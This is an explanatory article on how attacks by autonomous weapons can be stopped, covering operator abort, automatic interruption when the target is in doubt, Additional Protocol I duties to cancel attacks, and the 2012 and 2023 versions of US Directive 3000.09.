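# Stopping an autonomous weapon: operator abort, and automatic interruption when the target is in doubt

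## How an autonomous attack unfolds and where it can be stopped

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow tasks. Air-defence systems on ships and on land can be set to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, sat anchored to the ocean floor, listened for hostile submarines and was built to release a torpedo when it detected one. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes the mine in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead and circle over an area until a target appears, have extended the same principle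 to offensive use. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Existing air-defence systems generally pick their targets with simple, rule-based software, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

No person has to do anything between activation and impact. Should someone be able to halt the attack during that interval (an operator abort)? And should the weapon break off the attack automatically when its measured uncertainty about the target is too high (a self-interruption)? On the first question, the ICRC (2022) has asked states for rules that ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

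Operator abort and automatic interruption are separate questions because they have different requirements. An operator abort needs a working link, a person who is watching and enough time. Automatic interruption can work without any of these, but it needs software that produces a measure of its uncertainty, such as a confidence score, and a limit at which the attack must end. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, accordingly puts human supervision and built-in fail-safes under different headings. Supervision is part of the interaction between person and machine, while designers and users set the fail-safes before launch.

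The two stops also catch different mistakes. If a civilian bus pulls up beside an enemy tank, a person watching the video may notice the bus and call off the attack, while the recognition software still correctly identifies the tank with high confidence. If smoke blurs the image, the software's confidence score may drop below its limit and trigger an interruption while the operator is looking at another screen.

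### One attack, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, an army sends a small armed drone to destroy armoured vehicles inside a marked square of countryside. Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain.

First, a commander sets the area, the time limit and the type of target, and switches the weapon on. CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person chooses the target or target group before activation, from autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves after a person activates them. At this stage, the commander can prevent the attack by not activating the weapon. This requires no communications link or quick reflexes, but it depends entirely on what the commander can foresee. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack in the legal sense begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the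 weapon's criteria is in danger from then on, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. A competing interpretation is that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects something. Under the first interpretation, the legal duty to cancel a mistaken attack covers the whole flight, including hours in which the drone has found nothing.

The drone then searches for a target. An operator with a link can intervene most easily at this stage, by recalling the drone, sending it elsewhere or deactivating it, which means switching off the whole weapon or its ability to attack. But a link has drawbacks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small search weapon called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out as far as 70 miles and search a box of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of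 unintended attacks was too high. CNAS notes that a data link could have solved the problem, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

When the sensors detect an object, the software tries to identify it by comparing the sensor data with stored patterns of approved targets. Doubt about a particular object can first arise during identification, so a self-interruption rule can act from this point on. The drone then selects one of the matching objects to attack. An operator can now cancel that target without deactivating the weapon, and the drone goes back to searching. Having both options lets the operator correct a single mistake without giving up the mission, which probably makes an operator who has doubts more willing to step in.

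Engagement is the commitment to strike, when a drone begins its dive or a gun turret or missile battery opens fire. This is the last moment at which a veto can prevent the turret or battery from firing at all. After that, the strike can be stopped only by an abort in flight, which requires a projectile that can receive a command and act on it. This rules out bullets, but a drone in its final approach can, at least in principle, pull up, steer for empty ground or destroy itself in the air.

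The final approach of some weapons is too short to give a usable chance to stop the attack. The American CBU-105 is an air-dropped dispenser that glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. Only seconds pass between their release and the attack.

No command can undo an attack after impact, but deactivating the weapon may still prevent the next one. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016; passage reproduced by Gizmodo) warned that a failing autonomous weapon could, in the extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. Stopping a turret with hundreds of rounds can therefore save other people even after it has hit its first victim. After a single-use drone hits, a stop command helps only if other drones of the same model are in the air with the same fault.

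Self-destruction is somewhat separate from this sequence. An operator can command it, or it can work as a fail-safe. The fail-safes that Boulanin and colleagues describe (stopping, self-destructing or returning to a set area) act when the weapon leaves its permitted area, exceeds its permitted time or malfunctions. A clock or a map coordinate can trigger them, so a weapon may have excellent fail-safes of this kind and still have no rule for what to do when it is working properly, within its permitted area and time, but about to hit the wrong vehicle.

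### How much is left to a person

How many of these stops a person controls depends on how people and software divide the work. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapts a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, changing levels 4 and 5. The right-hand column below shows what each level implies for stopping an attack.

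| Level | Division of work | How a person prevents or stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By not starting it |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By choosing none |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | By withholding approval |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks under human supervision | By overriding the choice or aborting the attack |
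| 5 | A program selects and attacks according to goals set at planning or activation | No means after activation |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most for the first question. If the operator is silent, asleep or cut off by jamming, a level 3 weapon does not attack, but a level 4 weapon can go ahead unless its designers have added a rule for link loss. Level 4 weapons are operator-supervised, which means they attack by themselves while a person watches and can override them. Only levels 4 and 5 meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the border is less sharp than it looks in a table. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the operator's approval at level 2 or 3 is only a reflex, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon that passes for a remote-controlled one.

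Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default. They would allow level 3 where planners have already chosen the target, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts. They would allow level 4 only for purely defensive systems, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. They reject level 5, even with limits on area and time, unless those limits are so tight that every targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

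Work disagrees, calling a blanket demand for supervision with a power to deactivate "neither realistic nor desirable". He uses the 40 submunitions as his example. By his count, 40 people would each have to watch one submunition and permit or abort its attack. He adds that such a rule could push commanders back to unguided weapons that harm more civilians. The example is good evidence that a person can't stop that particular weapon in its last few seconds, but weaker evidence against an earlier stop. One person could still keep the dispenser from opening, and CNAS itself allows for human review at intermediate steps where feasible and valuable.

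A 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can or cannot do after activation. This is partly right, because a commander who chooses the area and time badly will leave the supervisor with too many problems to catch. But a commander's choices before launch cannot account for everything that happens afterwards, such as a bus arriving in the area.

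### Target profiles

An autonomous weapon needs a supervisor because the person who activates it may not know what it will hit. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, explained why in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles, the sets of sensed conditions under which a weapon will apply force. A commander using an ordinary shell or bomb picks a place and time where the target should be, whereas one using a profile-based weapon picks a kind of target, and the weapon applies force wherever and whenever its sensors register a match within the permitted area and period.

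Land mines show the mechanism in its crudest form. Designers want a typical anti-personnel mine to explode under an enemy soldier, but the profile they build is "a weight greater than 10 kg", which also fits children, cattle and cars. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg has a narrower profile, but a civilian tractor would still set it off. The objects that fit a profile never perfectly match the ones its designer has in mind.

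The same holds for more advanced sensors. If the drone in the example recognises vehicles by the heat of their engines, it will register civilian vans as readily as armoured carriers. In an illustrative case where its square contains one carrier and nine vans, and it is equally likely to come across any of them first, the chance that it will use its single warhead on the carrier is one in ten. Narrowing the profile helps, but the stricter the match, the more often the weapon will pass over a genuine target that sits at an odd angle or has a cold engine.

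Some proposals add a second profile for things that must not be hit, so that the weapon would hold its fire if it detected, say, the emblem on an ambulance. Article 36 is wary of this because an exclusion list protects only what the sensors can recognise. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but such a list shifts the burden onto civilians to be recognisable as civilian.

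Target profiles also limit self-interruption. A weapon can stop itself when the match between an object and the profile is uncertain, but not when the profile itself is wrong. If the profile is "hot engine", a van with a hot engine matches it perfectly, so a rule that measures only the match will not stop the attack. A pressure plate does not measure even how uncertain the match is.

### The abort window

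Whether a supervisor can put such a mistake right is partly a matter of arithmetic. The abort window is the time between the moment a person can see an error and the last moment at which a stop still works. How much of it is usable in the final approach follows from a simple sum:

usable abort window = (recognition distance ÷ speed) − link delay − decision time − time to divert

Recognition distance is the distance from the weapon to the object when a person can first tell what the object is. Link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the operator plus the time the command takes to reach the weapon. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

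If the operator recognises the object when a drone diving at 50 metres per second is 600 metres away, there are 12 seconds until impact. The link takes 1 second, the decision 5 and the drone's swerve 2, so the abort succeeds with 4 seconds to spare. A missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers the same 600 metres in 2.4 seconds. If its abort also takes 8 seconds, it comes 5.6 seconds too late to prevent the mistake. The operator would have to recognise the object from more than 400 metres away to stop the drone in time, and from more than 2,000 metres away to stop the missile.

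Each of the deductions can grow. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between an operator's decision and its execution at milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link and the data it carries. With a one-minute delay, even the slow drone would need a recognition distance of 3,350 metres. If the enemy jams the link, the operator's abort command cannot reach the weapon, whatever the recognition distance.

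Decision time is the hardest term to estimate. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US policy group ARI, proposes a minimum decision time for the operator, on the ground that a person without at least a few seconds to process the situation can start rubber-stamping. Commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt, so it would not apply in some of the cases where the window is shortest. The 5 seconds in the sum also depend on the operator already being alert and looking at the right picture. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and one person cannot follow the target, its surroundings and the state of the weapon at once. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that a safe operation needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety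 officer, so a drone with one warhead would need three people.

If the weapon interrupts itself, there is no link delay, and computing time replaces the time a human needs to decide. The fast missile has 2.4 seconds, and diverting takes 2, so the software would have 0.4 seconds to detect the problem and act. This assumes that the software can detect the problem at the same 600 metres and that the missile can divert at least as quickly as the drone. At some speeds, therefore, only the weapon's own rule could still stop the attack in time, though this does not show that the rule is reliable.

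The calculation applies to a weapon's final dive toward its target. The operator of a circling drone may have many minutes to stop the attack before the dive begins. For an air-defence battery, the time available depends on the speed of the approaching object, and the most useful way to stop an attack is to decide not to fire.

After a successful abort, the drone still has to come down somewhere. Even if it swerves away with 4 seconds to spare, it still carries its warhead and any remaining battery charge or fuel. It may return to its launch point, if it has the range and someone can safely receive an armed aircraft. It may circle and search again, which only moves the danger elsewhere. It may crash in a field and leave an unexploded charge for someone to find, or destroy itself and scatter fragments over the people below. Someone has to choose among these options, and if the link may fail,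 they have to choose before launch.

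## Additional Protocol I: the duty to cancel an attack and the rule on doubt

The main treaty rules on when an attacker must hold fire or break off an attack are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, which applies to wars between states. Its articles do not mention weapons that choose their own targets, so lawyers have to work out how rules written with pilots and gunners in mind apply to them. Article 57, on cancelling attacks, is mainly relevant to operator abort, while Articles 50 and 52, on doubt, are mainly relevant to self-interruption.

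### The wording

Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take to spare civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), they must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker may therefore have to spare a lawful target, such as a tank with a crowded bus beside it.

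Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A hotel can qualify by its use while troops are sleeping there, but it normally stops qualifying when they leave.

The rule on doubt covers people and some objects. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. This presumption does not cover tanks or warships. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply.

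Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible" to check beforehand that the target is lawful. The sentence on cancelling an attack contains neither phrase and, taken literally, allows no exceptions. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, describes a softer duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC words the rule the same way when it states customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of the general practice of states.

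Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. When Algeria joined the Protocol in 1989, it tied "feasible" to "the information and means available at the time", in a declaration included in the treaty collection of WIPO, a UN agency. The negotiators deliberately chose flexible language. They rejected a draft duty to "ensure" that targets were military, as Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Britain called an absolute duty unrealistic, and Belgium argued that precautions were a matter of means rather than results. A commander who does everything feasible to verify a target but still hits a civilian house has not broken the rule on verification.

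### Who has to obey

The Protocol entered into force on 7 December 1978 and had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye never signed. Several of these states are leading makers of armed drones. Customary law still binds states that are not parties, and *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) includes the precautions in Article 57(2) among the rules that apply to every state.

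According to Sari, most states now hold that these duties extend below senior commanders, although Switzerland and Austria argued during the negotiations that only senior commanders could realistically carry them out. The British military manual applies the duties to anyone who "has any discretion in the way the attack is carried out", from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. An operator who watches a drone and can call it off has some discretion, so on the British test the duty probably applies to the operator as well as the commander who ordered the launch.

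### Whether someone must be able to recall the weapon

The strict reading of Article 57 starts from the purpose of the duty to cancel. Circumstances can change between planning and impact, and if nobody can recall the weapon, the attacker cannot respond. The drafting history gives this reading some support. According to Sari, the ICRC explained in 1973 that the draft gave separate duties to those who launch an attack because the planners' earlier observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly since.

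McFarland makes a more general argument in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of his 2022 article in the *Journal of Conflict & Security Law*. He accepts that the law does not explicitly require any particular type or degree of human intervention. But he argues that the law places its duties on people, who must keep the practical ability to fulfil them. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does. An operator whose duties include cancelling a mistaken attack lacks the means to do so if they receive no picture or cannot send a command.

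McFarland notes that states often tolerate missiles that cannot be steered in flight and mines left unattended for long periods, and he does not conclude that every weapon needs a live link. He proposes treating the requirement as risk management. The responsible person should watch for developments that raise the risk of an unlawful strike to an unacceptable level, and respond to them. Autonomous weapons bring risks of their own, such as software that fails in situations its developers did not prepare it for, or a fault that keeps repeating because nobody can step in.

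His principle that people must be able to fulfil their duties is hard to reject, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is about whether the duty to cancel an attack continues after the weapon is launched.

Jensen, an American law professor, denies that the law requires human judgment in targeting. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which machines may one day perform as well as people or better. He quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who argued in 2019 that human control can be useful but should not be "an end in itself".

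Jensen points out that an attacker cannot recall a shell after firing it. He cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observed in 2015 that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. The attacker must keep checking until launch and cancel if the attack becomes unlawful before then. Jensen's argument is a strong objection to the strict reading, which would outlaw ordinary artillery if armies applied it consistently.

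Yet Jensen asks more of autonomous weapons than of shells. He writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack on "either" external "or" internal evidence. External evidence could be an operator's warning, and internal evidence could be a new sensor reading. His wording leaves open whether a weapon must be able to act on both. If one is enough, a weapon without a live link to an operator could comply by interrupting its own attack, and the legal case for such a link would be much weaker.

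Flight time probably explains the difference between a shell and a loitering drone better than autonomy does. The catapult is a good comparison for a shell, which usually lands within a minute or two, before much can change on the ground. It is a poor comparison for a newer version of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

The ICRC avoids the problem of the catapult by asking what was feasible when the commander chose the weapon. It holds that using an autonomous weapon does not itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, and using it is feasible, the law may require the commander to choose it. The same applies when only one of two autonomous weapons allows quick intervention. A built-in safety feature, such as a self-deactivation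 mechanism, does not fulfil the duty merely by being present.

This answers the objection about artillery, because a gunner who has only ordinary shells has no recallable shell to choose. It also prevents an army from escaping the duty by leaving the radio out of its weapons. But feasibility includes military considerations, so an army with three recallable drones and thirty others could argue that it needed the three elsewhere. An army that expected jamming could argue that a link would not have worked.

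The ICRC thinks designers should let users monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. But even the ICRC does not insist on a link in every case. Where designers cannot provide this control, it says the weapon must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

The ICRC reports that people supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. This practice is weak evidence of a legal duty, because armies also supervise weapons to avoid shooting their own troops. On the most defensible reading, existing law does not generally require a live link to the operator, but does require one when using a recallable weapon is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians.

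### How much doubt is enough

The presumption of civilian status needs a doubt threshold, the level of uncertainty above which an attacker must stop or look again. States have not agreed on one. The table applies the standards Sari has collected to a hypothetical attacker who has good reason to think a truck is 60% likely to be in military use. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because only Norway's wording translates easily into a figure.

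| Standard | Wording | The truck at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol (1987) | Even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information | Look again |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Unclear, though 40% is arguably substantial |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful | Attack permitted |
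| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Probably no attack |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" | Depends on the evidence behind the belief |

The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* sets the American standard. Earlier editions denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision moved closer to the Protocol by telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Being a man of military age is not enough by itself. The Supreme Court of Israel, another non-party, ruled in 2006 that the army needed "well based" information before it could treat a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities, and called the army's burden a heavy one.

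Critics of the strictest standard argue that it would rule out too many attacks, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Michael Schmitt and Eric Widmar, whom Sari cites, add that slight doubt will almost always remain when an enemy hides among civilians. The ICRC commentary is milder than this criticism implies, since it tells planners to ask for more information rather than give up the attack at once. But a planner who can never remove the last doubt would have to keep asking. Norway's standard, by contrast, would allow too many attacks. If an army attacked 100 trucks, each with a 51% chance of being a lawful target, it should expect to hit about 49 unlawful ones.

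Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold of certainty. The certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a misidentification would create. On this view, an army might act on weaker evidence against a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a city than against a parked truck. This matches how people weigh evidence elsewhere, but it makes the rule harder to enforce, because an attacker can defend a mistake by claiming that a great deal was at stake.

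### Whether the threshold can be a number

A weapon that interrupts its own attack needs a fixed instruction, such as "break off if the confidence score falls below 0.9". The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce the legal assessment of a person to a formula or a numerical value in a target profile. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If the thief wants to help the enemy, the theft counts as taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts, but they may not if the motive is private profit. A sensor could record the same scene in both cases. The ICRC also doubts that objects can be assessed by formula, though less so for tanks, radars and warships, whose military character rarely depends on context.

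Sari replies that the rule on doubt specifies what must happen when the information falls short, but leaves open who or what has to notice. A weapon that withholds fire whenever its confidence in a match is too low gives effect to the presumption, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. He would judge the chosen confidence level by whether a reasonable commander would accept it in the circumstances. Sari also records Damian Copeland's objection that the word "doubt" seems to describe something that happens in a human mind, so a state could insist that only people may apply the rule.

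Sari's argument is stronger on this point, since software that holds fire protects a civilian as well as a human's doubt would. But the ICRC's thief shows a problem even if software may apply the rule. A confidence score measures how well an object fits the target profile, whereas Articles 50 and 52 concern its legal status. An object that fits the profile of a hostile air-defence radar is almost always a lawful target, but fitting a profile doesn't settle the status of a person, or of a truck that might be carrying either ammunition or furniture. A numerical threshold can therefore largely implement the presumption in attacks on some military equipment, but does very little to implement it in attacks on people or ordinary vehicles.

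Sari's sliding standard creates another difficulty. If the required certainty depends on what is at stake, a level that suits an empty desert may be too low once the target drives into a village. Either the software must adjust the level during flight, or the commander must choose one high enough for the worst place the weapon could reach. Setting and testing that level is a separate technical problem.

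### Who verifies a target that the weapon chooses

If a drone chooses its target after launch, nobody can fulfil the duty to verify that target beforehand. Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object under attack, not to its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the object the sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry.

He divides verification into four tasks. Someone or something must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one checked earlier. He calls this last task individuation.

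With the Harpy, people make the legal judgements before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store the radars' signals in a library and set the required level of certainty. The weapon then detects a signal, compares it with the library and confirms the individual radar. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, to search for several types of vehicle. The bomb would have to rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, rank the vehicles it found and track the selected one until impact. Much more of the verification would depend on how well the software worked.

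Sari therefore concludes that nobody can complete verification when the weapon is activated. National manuals support the same conclusion even for human attackers. Under Danish and Norwegian rules, a place on an approved target list is not sufficient verification, and Norway requires its forces to identify a person again after losing sight of them.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can do so only before activation. They must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike, throughout the area and period of use, will be lawful. Sari sees a contradiction in this position, because if only people may verify each target, and they cannot do so before the weapon finds it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

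The ICRC could answer Sari's objection, at least in some settings. If a commander knows that only enemy warships can enter a stretch of sea during the next hour, a judgment about everything there is also a judgment about each ship. That reasoning fails on a public road. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, areas and duration help create conditions in which the reasoning works, and Sari's objection is most convincing where those limits are missing.

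Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that remain after launch. The weapon can send what it senses to a person, who makes the remaining judgments, though this slows the attack. Its software can make those judgments instead, but he considers current systems unable to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or the weapon can disengage at any sign of danger to civilians, which requires less capable software but makes the weapon much less useful.

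In his view, the duty to do everything feasible requires an army to involve people where they can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. But if the military disadvantage of involving them would far outweigh the added protection, he would allow the machine to perform all four tasks, provided that it can meet the threshold of doubt and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. In practice, whether full delegation is lawful therefore depends on evidence of how a particular weapon performs in particular surroundings.

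### A truck with civilians aboard

In another hypothetical case, a commander launches a drone at noon to destroy enemy trucks on a stretch of road. The only truck there matches the target profile, and only soldiers are near it. At 12:02, ten civilians climb aboard. The drone will hit the truck at 12:06.

If this is an army truck, it is a military objective, and the attacker has to judge whether the likely deaths of ten civilians would be excessive. For an empty supply truck, they almost certainly would be. For a truck carrying rockets to a launcher that is shelling a town, commanders might disagree about whether they would be. If it is a farm truck that soldiers borrowed and have since returned, it is a civilian object again, and the attacker must cancel, however useful destroying it might be. The ICRC likewise says that requisitioned vehicles are lawful targets only while the army is using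 them.

An operator who sees the passengers on live video has up to four minutes to act. If the truck is now civilian or the harm would be excessive, the operator must call off the attack. The operator could not avoid this duty by switching off the video, because the ICRC expects attackers to keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible.

Suppose instead that the drone has no link and nobody sees the civilians. Nothing has "become apparent", so the commander has not breached the duty to cancel, and any fault lies in the decision to launch. That decision may well have been lawful on a closed military road, but probably not on one full of refugees looking for a lift, because the ICRC requires users to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

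In the hardest version, a scout sees the civilians and radios the commander. The facts are now apparent, but the commander has no way to reach the drone. On the strict reading, continuing the attack violates Article 57, and the army should not have used a drone that left it unable to stop the attack. On the feasibility reading, the commander has no further duty to cancel, because cancelling is impossible. Jensen would still object to the drone if it could not respond to either the scout's warning or its own sensors. The ICRC would ask whether the commander could have used a recallable drone or launched from closer to the road. If a closer launch had cut the flight from six minutes to one, the strike would have been over before the civilians arrived.

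A doubt threshold might not help. The truck has the same shape with people in the back, so software that gave it a confidence score of 0.97 at noon may give it the same score at 12:06. To save the passengers, the drone would need to look for people as well as trucks and break off the attack when it found any. It would then also spare a truck full of soldiers, and it could still miss civilians under a canvas roof.

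Doubt matters more to an operator with a poor picture, who can see figures climbing aboard but cannot tell whether they are soldiers. Article 50(1) requires an operator in doubt to treat the figures as civilians and weigh the expected harm accordingly, so the duty to cancel can often apply even when it is not yet apparent that they are civilians. The outcome could still depend on the operator's nationality. Under Norway's standard, an operator who thought the figures slightly more likely to be soldiers than civilians could continue the attack, whereas a French operator would have to be reasonably certain that they were soldiers.

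## US Directive 3000.09: ending an engagement or asking the operator

The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, but since 2012 it has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive is an internal order, so it does not bind other armies, and the department can rewrite it. One of its rules resembles self-interruption. Under this rule, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits on matters such as time and place must end the attack or request input from its operator. Doubt about the target's identity does not trigger the rule.

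### The version in force

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists another version from May 2017, but the first major update came in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the update did not radically change the policy, and noted that the new text could stay valid for up to ten years.

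The directive may not last that long. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum does not repeal the 2023 text, which is probably still in force.

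The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It requires AI systems for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An update could turn that into a requirement to build in an operator abort. But the definition has no time limit, so repairing the software after a bad strike might satisfy it too. The memorandum is stricter about who can disable a system, and prohibits any company from being able to disable one that American forces depend on for their missions.

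### The clauses of 2012 and 2023

The table compares the clauses on stopping in the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" more input from a human operator before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" more input from an operator before continuing |
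| Turning functions on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators | The same |
| Supervised weapons that need no senior review | Local defence of crewed sites and platforms against sudden or massed attacks, without selecting humans as targets | Similar defence against materiel targets, now including networked defences and the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | If communications fail, no attack on targets that a person has not already selected | No mention of communications in the matching clause, which excludes weapons with an autonomous mode |
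| AI that behaves in unintended ways | No separate rule | The department must be able to disengage or deactivate it |

Both versions exclude mines, cyber weapons, and unguided munitions. The CAPTOR mine would therefore presumably fall outside the directive, although it did what the directive regulates in other weapons.

### Ending an attack that exceeds its limits

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks inside a marked square until 15:00. At 14:59 it detects a tank 90 seconds away. It cannot reach the tank in time, so it must end the engagement or ask the operator. The same applies if the tank leaves the square during the chase, or if fog comes down and the commander has allowed attacks only in clear weather.

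The 2012 wording would have covered only the time limit. A drone that followed its tank out of the square and into a town could have complied with that clause by striking before 15:00. Adding the area was an improvement, because where an attack happens affects civilians at least as much as when it happens.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" may matter more than it appears to. Read literally, the 2012 clause let a weapon continue once it had asked for input, even if no one replied. A weapon that must obtain input cannot continue without a reply, so it must end the engagement if the enemy is jamming its link.

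However, the testing requirement is now weaker. In 2012 testing had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, whereas since 2023 it has had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test programme can rule out every failure, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

These limits would not stop a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank at the permitted time, in the permitted area and in good weather. The commander could add a limit that would, for example by forbidding any attack with a confidence score below 0.9. That would plausibly count as an operational constraint, so the drone would have to end the attack or ask the operator if the score fell below 0.9. The directive's rule on ending engagements therefore allows a doubt threshold but does not require one.

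Elsewhere, the 2023 text makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum levels of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. Those levels describe a weapon's overall performance. A drone that correctly identified 98 of 100 vehicles in trials might pass, yet do little better than guessing when a vehicle is half hidden.

### Switching the weapon off

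Both versions require an interface with clear procedures for activating and deactivating "system functions". The clause does not specify how long the controls must keep working, so a launcher with a clearly labelled off switch could arguably comply even if the switch had no effect on a missile in flight. The 2023 text adds that the interface should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. That should help an operator who might otherwise wait for an approval prompt when the weapon is about to attack.

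The 2023 version also incorporates the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This comes closer to an operator abort, but it covers only AI, which excludes many existing air-defence weapons that choose their targets with simple rules. It also does not specify whether a person or the software must disengage the system. Because it applies only to unintended behaviour, it may not cover a drone that works as designed after the reason for the attack has disappeared.

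The directive's clearest requirement for an operator abort is in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Such a weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement, even after a malfunction, before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be in this category. Being in it mainly helps a weapon avoid the senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three senior officials must approve the weapon each time.

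The exemption covers defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive therefore gives its lightest procedure to weapons whose supervisors may have only seconds to act. Supporters usually argue that these weapons protect people from incoming fire and shoot mainly at objects, but "materiel" means equipment, which presumably includes crewed aircraft.

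Under the 2012 text, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the senior review's requirements, apart from the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The requirements that could be waived included the check that a weapon would end an engagement or ask the operator when it could not finish in time. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 text for continuing to allow certain waivers.

### When communications fail

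In 2012 the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets if the link failed or degraded. A drone on its way to a bunker that its operator had already selected could still hit it, but could not look for another target. The rule did not apply to autonomous weapons.

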